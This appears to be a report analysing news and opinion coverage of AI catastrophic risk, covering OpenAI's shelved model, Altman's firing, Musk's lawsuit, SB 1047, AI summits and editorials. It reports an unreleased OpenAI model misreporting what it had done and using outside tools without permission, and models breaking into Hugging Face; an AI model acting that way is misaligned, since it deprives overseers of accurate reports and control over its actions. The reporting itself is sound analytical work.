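On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal published *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). OpenAI had planned to put the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and the company decided to work on the safety of later models instead.

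Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had got worse than its predecessor in two ways:

- It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done.
- It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Both faults bear on loss of control, since people supervising a system need to know what it has done and be able to limit what it does next. But the account came from an executive in an interview, and outsiders could not check it by testing the unreleased model. Jain's account is credible partly because cancelling a launch is expensive. The account also makes OpenAI look careful, at a time when the public had been reading about AI systems going rogue.

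*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation the same day. "Shelves" suggests the company might return to the model, while the Journal's "scraps" suggests OpenAI had abandoned it.

A news outlet can get an exclusive without investigating. In August, OpenAI "told Axios first" that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in its Astra model to attack computer systems, as Axios stated in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The news was important, and OpenAI chose what to disclose and when. If the news had leaked, someone else would have made those choices, including what to leave out.

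### The New Yorker on Sam Altman

The most thorough long investigation of 2025 or 2026 was by Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who published some 16,000 words on Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026. They spent 18 months on it, interviewed more than 100 people, and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. They asked whether people could trust him with a technology he had described as a possible threat to humanity.

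Their main documents were memos and notes by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The article describes these as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz told the magazine's editor, David Remnick, that there was "not one smoking gun". The case is built from many incidents, from a doubtful boast about ping-pong to claims that Altman misled board members and executives about what safety testing a product required.

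Several findings bear more directly on catastrophic risk:

- OpenAI's leaders had once considered offering AGI to competing powers, including China and Russia. Some staff threatened to quit. The plan came to nothing, and OpenAI says it was one of many ideas.
- Leike had written to the board that the company was going off the rails on its safety mission.
- The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal, gave its findings orally. OpenAI published only a press release of about 800 words.

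Altman attributed the complaints to a habit of pleasing people and avoiding conflict, which he said he had largely moved past. His critics also have their own interests. Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor and Sutskever founded another AI company, so their memos are strong evidence of what they thought at the time but weaker evidence that they were right. The complaints are more credible because many people made the same one, including investors who had a financial reason to defend him.

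No single change that followed was comparable to the release of OpenAI's former staff from their agreements. Farrow thought the main effect was that people had begun to discuss Altman's honesty openly. He called for legal protection for AI whistleblowers and for written records of internal investigations. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare, discusses how Altman had sold his products to regulators and world leaders.

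### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled its commercial arm. The board's duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, even if investors lost money. On 17 November it used its greatest power and dismissed Altman, who was back within five days. The coverage went roughly as follows:

- **Friday 17 November:** The board dismisses Altman over a video call at noon and says that he was "not consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, takes over. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigns.
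- **Saturday 18 November:** De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, report for The Washington Post that some employees saw Altman's commercial ambitions as a betrayal of the mission. In a leaked memo, an OpenAI executive says that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices. The Verge reports talks about Altman's return.
- **Sunday 19 November:** Reporters follow the negotiations almost hour by hour. Hao and Charlie Warzel publish an account in The Atlantic. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, finds that it strongly supports the theory of a conflict between fast commercial growth and caution. That night the board appoints Emmett Shear, a technology executive, as interim chief.
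- **Monday 20 November:** Microsoft offers jobs to Altman and Brockman, and about 90% of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, says that he regrets it. Shear writes that the board did not act over a specific disagreement about safety.
- **Tuesday 21 November:** The New York Times describes a year of bickering. Altman had complained that a research paper by Helen Toner, a director, seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work and praise Anthropic's. Late that evening, OpenAI announces a deal for his return with a new board.
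- **Wednesday 22 November:** Reuters reports that researchers had warned the board of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen their letter, and a person familiar with the matter tells The Verge that the board never received one.

The board's silence shaped the coverage. Patel recalls that board members would not take calls, and that he broke a reporter's rule by warning a source that the board would lose if it didn't explain itself. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, couldn't get an explanation either. According to Farrow, people looked for a conventional reason, such as embezzlement or a sex crime. When they found none, they largely overlooked the board's actual argument, that many small deceptions matter more when the technology is this dangerous.

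### What came out later

Later testimony changed what was publicly known about some of the people involved. The New York Times story that Willison examined presented Sutskever's vote as unexpected. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He began the memo by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Murati, who appeared in coverage during the week of the firing mainly as Altman's temporary replacement and then as a supporter of his return.

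In its March 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI attributed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman to a breakdown in trust and said that concerns about product safety had not caused it. This seemed to refute the early reports of a clash over safety.

Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes that Altman told directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without its approval, and the directors learned of this by chance from an employee. Directors can't do their job if they can't rely on what they hear about safety checks, so the dispute about Altman's honesty was partly about safety, even if he had not put anyone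 in danger.

Hao's *Empire of AI*, published the same month as Hagey's book, also covers the crisis but draws a different lesson. Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, describes Hao as one of the first journalists to get inside OpenAI and says she was alarmed by what she found. Hao argues that the people who want to hurry AGI and the people who fear it share a belief that justifies concentrating power in a few companies. On this view, a board of worried insiders was never an adequate safeguard. While Hagey's evidence helps readers judge whether the board had reason to act, Hao questions whether such a small group should have had the decision at all.

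### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and contributed $38 million in its first years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a for-profit business. He also owned a competing AI company, so he stood to gain if he won.

The filings made some of OpenAI's early history public, including a 2015 email in which Altman proposed to Musk a "Manhattan Project" for AI. They also showed how far fear of catastrophe had shaped the decision to start as a non-profit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jury heard about the founding, Brockman's personal journal, the attempt to fire Altman, robotic armies and museum stores.

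On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. News reports gave this point very different prominence:

| Report | How it presents the case |
|---|---|
| Daily Journal | The headline says that jurors never reached the main allegation |
| Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* | The headline gives the sum at stake, and the second paragraph says that the jury did not rule on the merits |
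| OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) | The headline gives the time limit as the reason, and the text describes a "bitter falling-out" between "two Silicon Valley titans" |
| Michigan Public (2026) | The first sentence says that Musk sued his "one-time business partner" too late, after the two fell out |

All four are accurate. The Daily Journal is a legal newspaper whose readers would want to know what a verdict settles. A reader who saw only "Jury sides with OpenAI" could think a court had approved the company's change of structure. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* explains that change, from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It also reports that the judge said she would dismiss an appeal "on the spot", although a higher court decides appeals.

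### What the drama brings in and leaves out

No content analysis of the crisis or trial coverage appears to exist, so nobody knows how often these stories used the corporate drama frame or how often they explained the board's duties. The articles above show that a story can do both. De Vynck and colleagues, for example, wrote about a fired executive and put the company's mission in the subheading.

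Dramatic coverage draws readers who would never open an article about non-profit governance. It also led reporters to find out who really held power at OpenAI. The board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, but when it did, Microsoft, other investors and the staff reversed the decision within days. That was important news for anyone who had been counting on the board to stop a dangerous project.

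The frame works less well when it presents financial interests as loyalty. Goldman recalled the staff as "a model of unity" when they threatened to leave. They also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal had put in doubt a deal in which investors were about to buy their shares. Piper explained to McKenzie that such sales were the main way for OpenAI's employees to turn their shares into cash. This helps to explain why a board with a duty to humanity had so few allies, though it doesn't mean that the staff were insincere.

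Newsrooms also have limited attention. An editor writing in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* thought the OpenAI story was important and praised much of the reporting, but described an impulse in newsrooms to move everyone onto such a story once the public is absorbed in it. Dozens of reporters then pursue the same negotiations, and few are free to find out what the directors knew about the tests on GPT-4, which Hagey reported more than a year later.

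## Coverage of AI laws and international summits

Governments responded to warnings of AI catastrophe by holding international summits from 2023 and proposing laws from 2024. News reports on both often focused on who was winning. Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of press coverage of the summits or of California's SB 1047, the best-known bill, so the main evidence is individual articles. These show how reporters told the story but not which version was most common.

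### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. Developers of these models would have had to:

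- write and follow a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy
- be able to shut the model down completely
- test the model, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm"
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees take concerns to state officials.

The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill therefore covered both misuse and loss of control. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the state could seek damages and a penalty. The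 penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which is $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

### Three versions of the story

The Fortune report *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) opens by calling the bill a flashpoint between people who want to regulate AI to make it safe and people who think regulation could stifle innovation.

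Other reports presented a split within the industry. A news story on the veto, reproduced by AllSides (2024), a site that rates outlets' political leanings, said the bill "had divided the AI industry". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and Yann LeCun opposed it, the same division as in their earlier disagreement about extinction. The Nation (2024) quotes LeCun as saying that AI start-ups would "just die", which seemed "pretty apocalyptic" to him.

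In the third version, the bill was a political contest. Wiener compared the dispute to the gang war between the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*, and Fortune put the comparison in the headline of Goldman's article. Goldman argued that the comparison made the issues seem less serious than they were, including the fear that regulation would entrench the largest companies. After the veto, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) described a venture capitalist's "winning crusade" against the bill. Supporters also presented the bill as a political contest. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on anonymous sources who backed the bill, says it will cover only the political fight and refers readers elsewhere for the bill's contents.

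The journalist Garrison Lovely reported full-time on California's AI safety bill SB 1047 for nearly three months and wrote eleven articles about it for outlets including The Verge, Time and Jacobin. Most of the titles, listed in *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*, are about who was fighting for or against the bill, such as Hollywood, AI workers and "Big Tech", and none names a provision. Lovely clearly favoured the bill, so another reporter's list might look different.

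The bill also drew attention away from more immediate harms. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* describes some of that year's more targeted AI bills as "significantly less publicized". The scale of the opposition may be one reason. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely credits the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with bringing exceptional attention to a state bill. The firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

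### What reports left out or got wrong

The table compares two long articles with the bill's main provisions. Goldman wrote one for business readers in July, and CJR published the other, a round-up of the debate for journalists, in August.

| Provision | Goldman | CJR |
|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | Over $100 million | "A certain size and power" |
| Full shutdown | Not mentioned | Mentioned, as a "kill switch" |
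| Yearly audit | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Incident reports | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| CalCompute | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Crimes by a model acting on its own | Not mentioned | Mentioned, without the minimum level of harm |

Two articles are too few to show what coverage was typical, but some of the provisions they left out carried over into Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, SB 53 kept incident reports, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, and required companies to publish their safety protocols. Newsom signed the bill in 2025.

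The last row of the table is an error as well as an omission. Under CJR's description, any death or property damage would count as a critical harm if the model's act would have been an intentional crime, but the bill required mass casualties or $500 million of damage. CJR also reported that the bill was going to the full state Senate, but the Senate had passed it in May and it was now before the Assembly.

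Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) identifies four false or doubtful claims that opponents made about the bill:

- **Certainty:** critics said developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. An earlier version asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty.
- **Perjury:** Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury requires a person to state something they know is false.
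- **Kill switch:** the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot control models they have released. Brookings considers this one ambiguous, since the wording was unclear until the final amendments.
- **Scope:** several critics said the bill would burden small developers, who would have fallen far below the cost threshold.

Reporters who quoted such claims did not always explain them. Goldman's article mentions the "penalty of perjury" twice without explaining what perjury is. It also repeats Wiener's reassurance that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. According to Brookings, the bill at that stage still allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

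Supporters' summaries could make the final bill look narrower than it was. Lovely writes that a company could be liable if its model caused a disaster with mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But the penalty clause had no such minimum, and careful readers disagreed about whether a smaller accident could lead to a penalty. Zeff (2025) makes the bill look too broad in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, saying only that the bill would have made companies liable for their systems' "potential harms".

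Frequent changes to the bill's text made mistakes in coverage more likely. The version history in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists ten sets of amendments between March and August. Legislators removed the penalty of perjury in August, so a description copied from a July article would have been out of date within weeks.

### Four summits

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023. DW's short history of the summits shows that their official theme moved from existential risk to economic growth. The table compares those themes with the angles of a few news reports.

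| Summit | Official theme | Main angle in the press | Place of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI safety, especially existential risk | AI danger, and whether Britain or the United States was leading | Led the agenda, shared the story |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety again | Unclear | Unclear |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action": governance and coordination | American refusal to cooperate; investment in France | Lost the story |
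| Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact": inclusive growth and sustainability | Chaos, investment and India's ambitions | Lost the story |

The British government chose catastrophic risk as the subject of the Bletchley Park summit, so reporters could hardly avoid it. Some still covered the event as a contest between allies. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) mentions coverage saying that the United States had "upstaged" the summit. Journalists had also begun to question the subject. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, objects to a Washington Post article from that July which called existential risk "purely hypothetical".

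The Seoul summit has the least available coverage. DW mentions it in one sentence, and there is too little evidence to say whether the coverage put safety first, as the agenda did.

In Paris, the conflict was between governments. Coste (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, a page on a French teaching site, reproduces the openings of two reports:

- **The Guardian:** "US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI".
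- **The New York Times:** "Vance, in First Foreign Speech, Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I."

Neither headline mentions safety. French media also had a domestic success to report, as in the broadcaster RFI's *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures* (Coffey).

The most colourful stories came from the Delhi summit. The Associated Press reported that a university had displayed a Chinese-made robot dog as its own work, in *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* (Roy, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei declined to hold hands for a photograph. Bloomberg's *Modi's Chaotic AI Summit Showed India's Clout and Constraints* (2026) covered both the disorder and India's bid for a leading role in AI.

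Catastrophic risk came up at the Delhi summit, but reporters mentioned it mostly in passing. Nolan (2026) opens *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* with Bengio, who had come to discuss the *International AI Safety Report* but was kept from the event by traffic and spoke over a blurry video link. Nolan does not say what the report found, and gives one sentence each to a declaration that 88 countries and organisations supported and to voluntary commitments by AI companies. The concerns in *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026) are job security and child safety. Wälde and Haeck (2026) note in *Oddest moments from India's AI summit* that American speakers urged less "AI doomerism".

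The press was only partly responsible for this change, because the organisers had changed the subject first. Reporters at Delhi who wanted to write about extinction would have had to look beyond the official programme's main themes.

### Washington in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The same day, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". News outlets chose different parts of the day to lead with:

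- **Fox Business** led with the new name. The accord comes second in the headline of Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- **The Star**, a Malaysian newspaper, led with rivalry between states in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite* Xi summit progress (2026) and put the accord in its summary.
- **Infosecurity Magazine** led with the accord. The summary of Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight.
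- **Axios** led with Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduces the accord's terms to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Basu explains that the one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The article contrasts Amodei, who called the accord "a start", with a Trump adviser who treated it as a success. Basu mentions existential risk only once, later in the article, in a passage about Anthropic's leaked share prospectus.

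"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but federal documents now use "Super Intelligence" for every kind of AI. A headline about a "Super Intelligence" website may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. Researchers who count the word to measure coverage of catastrophic risk will find a rise after September 2026 even if journalists write no more about the danger.

Coverage of Trump's statements suggested that he had changed his mind about AI. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". His tone had softened, but a reader who saw only the Reuters story could have expected him to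 support the kind of regulation he later opposed.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web covered the reaction under the headline "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". Journalists could easily present the leak as hypocrisy, because a company known for warning about AI risks had drafted a bill that safety advocates considered weak. The provisions were also newsworthy, because the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

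By early December, members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in ways that the word "strongest" does not convey:

- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
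- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

### The race with China

Rivalry with China appears in many of these stories as a reason not to regulate. Opponents of SB 1047 told Goldman that the bill could let China take the lead. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would weaken the United States' global leadership in technology.

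People with an interest in the outcome have promoted the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study of AI news, found that the Americans who most often cited competition to urge action came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

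*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to reach superintelligence. The paper adds that China might feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The two countries plainly do compete over AI, but competing to sell chips and software is different from racing to build superintelligence, and headlines about "the AI race" rarely distinguish between the two.

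Among content analyses of this rivalry, Nguyen and Hekman's *A 'New Arms Race'?* (2022) compares The Washington Post with Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, and Xie and Jiang's *Digital technology races between China and the US* (2025) examines American coverage of China's rise in technology. The first covers AI news in general and the second digital technology more broadly, so neither can show how often reports on safety laws use the race as an argument against those laws.

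### Why policy stories turn into contests

Political reporters often take over once a bill or an agreement reaches a government, and they usually write about support, opposition and power. Axios filed Basu's article under politics, and Fox Business did the same with Compton's, while the trade magazine's summary focused on the controls. But a reporter's specialism does not fully explain this focus. Goldman covered AI for Fortune and still wrote about a feud, partly because the bill's author offered her the comparison.

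Votes and deadlines also give editors a reason to publish on a particular day. Nine of Lovely's eleven articles appeared between the Assembly's vote on 28 August and the day after the veto. Bruinsma and colleagues review research that found similar spikes in news about generative AI around policy debates. Reports published quickly can get even simple facts wrong. Fortune (2024) reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, whereas Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, gives the final count as 48 to 16.

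SB 1047's limit of 10^26 operations is harder to report than a vote count because it needs explaining. A reporter could use the bill's definition of a large computing cluster, which was one capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, reaching the limit would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or between 11 and 12 days. This explanation takes a paragraph and still does not tell readers whether a model that reaches the limit would be dangerous. The $100 million threshold is easier to report, but it can make the bill sound like a tax on rich companies, when its purpose was to identify the most powerful models.

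Contest stories improve on earlier coverage in one way, because a story about a fight over a law shows readers that governments have a choice to make. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of British AI articles in its 2018 study were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. These articles treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter.

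## What editorial and opinion pages have argued

An unsigned editorial, which some British papers call a leading article, gives the official view of a newspaper or journal, while a signed column or guest essay gives only its writer's view. Scientific American printed a notice saying so under Hanna and Bender's *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

Treating the opinion essays a publication runs as its own position can be misleading, as three essays in Time magazine suggest. In August 2023 Time published Brauner and Chan's (2023) *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, which argued for discussing extinction and present harms together. A year later it ran *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), which called SB 1047 a "grave mistake". In September 2026 it published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) by Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI.

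Opinion pages show which arguments editors consider respectable enough to print. They are poor evidence of how reporters work, because many outlets keep news and opinion staff apart, and of what the public thinks, because editors choose the writers. Columnists sometimes treat news reporting as opinion. The American Spectator's *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, a column welcoming the veto of SB 1047, says that other outlets were "aghast" and includes among its evidence the Washington Post's description of the veto as a major win for technology companies and venture capitalists. That description reads like a news report of who won, and a reporter could have written it without wanting the bill to pass.

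### Editorials from 2023 to 2026

The Guardian's editorials changed emphasis during 2023. In April, The Guardian (2023) argued that a focus on apocalyptic scenarios overlooked existing problems, such as discrimination and false information. In November, the week of the Bletchley Park summit, The Guardian (2023) compared AI with nuclear energy, which carries "a credible risk of existential calamity", and called the threat too grave for the prime minister's light-touch approach. Both editorials called for regulation, and the April one described the government's plan to give existing regulators 12 months to write guidance as "laughable".

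Nature moved in the other direction, though over a longer period. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* describes a 2016 Nature editorial that defended the "legitimate concerns" of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking after a think tank mocked them with a "Luddite award". In June 2023 Nature published *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

Not every publication that accepted the risk supported strict rules. That same month, The Spectator's *Don't stifle AI* (2023) conceded that AI might become an "uncontrollable, possibly existential threat", but complained that leaders had gone from complacency to panic.

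Editorials on SB 1047 were partly about which level of government should act. The Los Angeles Times favored state action in its headline, *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). The Financial Times preferred federal rules, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times* (2024), which quotes the newspaper to disagree with it. The quotations do not show how serious the Financial Times thought the risk was.

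After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, at least three newspapers published editorials calling for action:

- **Sing Tao**, a Chinese-language newspaper, responded to the warning with *扛起AI治理的歷史擔當* (2026), or "Shouldering the historic responsibility of governing AI". It called for global cooperation and for companies to put weight on safety as they innovate.
- **The Irish Times** called for a pause. The Irish Times (2026) argued that countries needed to agree on regulation because the industry could not set its own rules.
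- **The Winnipeg Free Press** wanted guardrails immediately. Winnipeg Free Press' *Time for AI guardrails is right now* (2026) relays developers' fear that AI could become "a species unto itself" and tells readers to be very concerned.

The table covers these editorials and seven prominent outlets. Each entry gives the date, the position on the risk and the remedy. An empty cell does not mean the outlet published nothing.

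| Outlet | 2023 | SB 1047 debate, 2024 | September–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | | | |
| The Washington Post | | | |
| The Wall Street Journal | | | |
| Financial Times | | By mid-October: position on risk unclear; federal rules | |
| The Economist | | | |
| The Guardian | April: doom scenarios overlook present harms; regulation. November: grave threat; more than a light touch | | |
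| Nature | June: doomsday talk distracts; act on present risks | | |
| The Spectator | June: possibly existential; avoid stifling AI | | |
| Los Angeles Times | | August: insiders have raised the alarm; state regulation | |
| Sing Tao | | | 13 September: possible threat to humanity; global cooperation |
| The Irish Times | | | 17 September: serious enough for a pause; international agreement |
| Winnipeg Free Press | | | 2 October: loss of control is a serious worry; guardrails now |

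Signed articles cannot fill the gaps in the record of editorials. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* points readers to a New York Times essay on the threat of AI, but a guest writer, Stephen Witt, wrote it. The Washington Post's "purely hypothetical" article of July 2023 was not an editorial either.

### Does talk of doomsday distract from present harms?

Nature's editors wanted the doomsday talk to stop for two reasons. First, they argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it. In their view, this competition helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and its military side makes a catastrophic war more likely. Second, they argued that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

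California's SB 1047 counts against the point about regulation, because fear of catastrophe produced the bill and much of the industry fought it. *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, accused powerful technology interests of trying to kill the bill while claiming to support AI safety. The point about who dominates the conversation has more support, since industry sources outnumber academics in AI news generally.

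"Distraction" can also mean that attention is limited, so lawmakers who worry about extinction will do less about deepfakes or fraud. But the Los Angeles Times (2024) noted, alongside a guest essay on SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws in September 2024 to protect actors from misuse of AI and to address AI-generated falsehoods in political advertising, while SB 1047 awaited a decision. One state in one year is not enough to settle the question, and other bills may have received less attention. A survey experiment also found that extinction headlines did not reduce readers' concern about present harms.

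In a column for The Intercept published on 14 September 2026, Natasha Lennard argues that, whatever AI executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way for them to avoid the known harms of their products. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

Another explanation for the timing is that the AI labs had disclosed their models' break-ins that summer. Lennard also acknowledges that AI shares fell during the latest round of warnings, which doesn't fit well with the idea that predictions of doom bring in money. Her argument would be stronger if opposition to data centres had weakened after the warnings, or if politicians had dropped plans to deal with present harms.

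The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, but he wants urgent laws against present dangers such as fraud, sexual images of children and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He mainly objects that doom stories misplace responsibility. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, many reports called them "rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. She adds that staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

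This is a good argument for holding OpenAI responsible, but a weaker reason not to worry about loss of control. People who warn of it expect companies to make mistakes and fail to notice what their systems are doing. A model that can exploit those lapses is more dangerous than one that can't, so negligence and a dangerous model can both be part of the explanation.

### The reply to Nature

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly answered Nature within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price is not a neutral party, because he co-founded the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. He developed the reply into "Big bang, low bar", published in May 2024. The title is his slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

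A simple way to see why is to calculate the expected loss:

expected loss = probability × size of loss

A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected loss of 80 million lives. Even a chance of one in ten million has an expected loss of 800 lives. These figures count only the deaths, and Price thinks extinction would be a greater loss than that because the future of the biosphere would be lost too.

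Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, a supplier, had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, so the engineers' estimate was far closer.

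The Challenger example helps to answer Ball's complaint that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% seems "plucked out of thin air". Price replies to this kind of objection that risk estimates are often imprecise and contested, and that decision-makers must use expert judgement anyway. But the comparison has limits, as Price partly concedes. The Challenger engineers were judging a system they had designed and knew how the seals could fail, while Hubinger was forecasting what a future technology would do to the whole world.

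Price also suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%, which is 500,000 times higher. The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the first is for a single flight and the second is for an entire technology. With some 100,000 flights a day, airlines still have a few serious accidents a year and can learn from them, whereas nobody could learn from extinction.

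An obvious worry is that the rule would justify almost any precaution. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minuscule chance of it seems to make handing over the money worthwhile. Price answers that people should rely on experts to screen out such claims, and that experts put the probability of an AI disaster far above minuscule.

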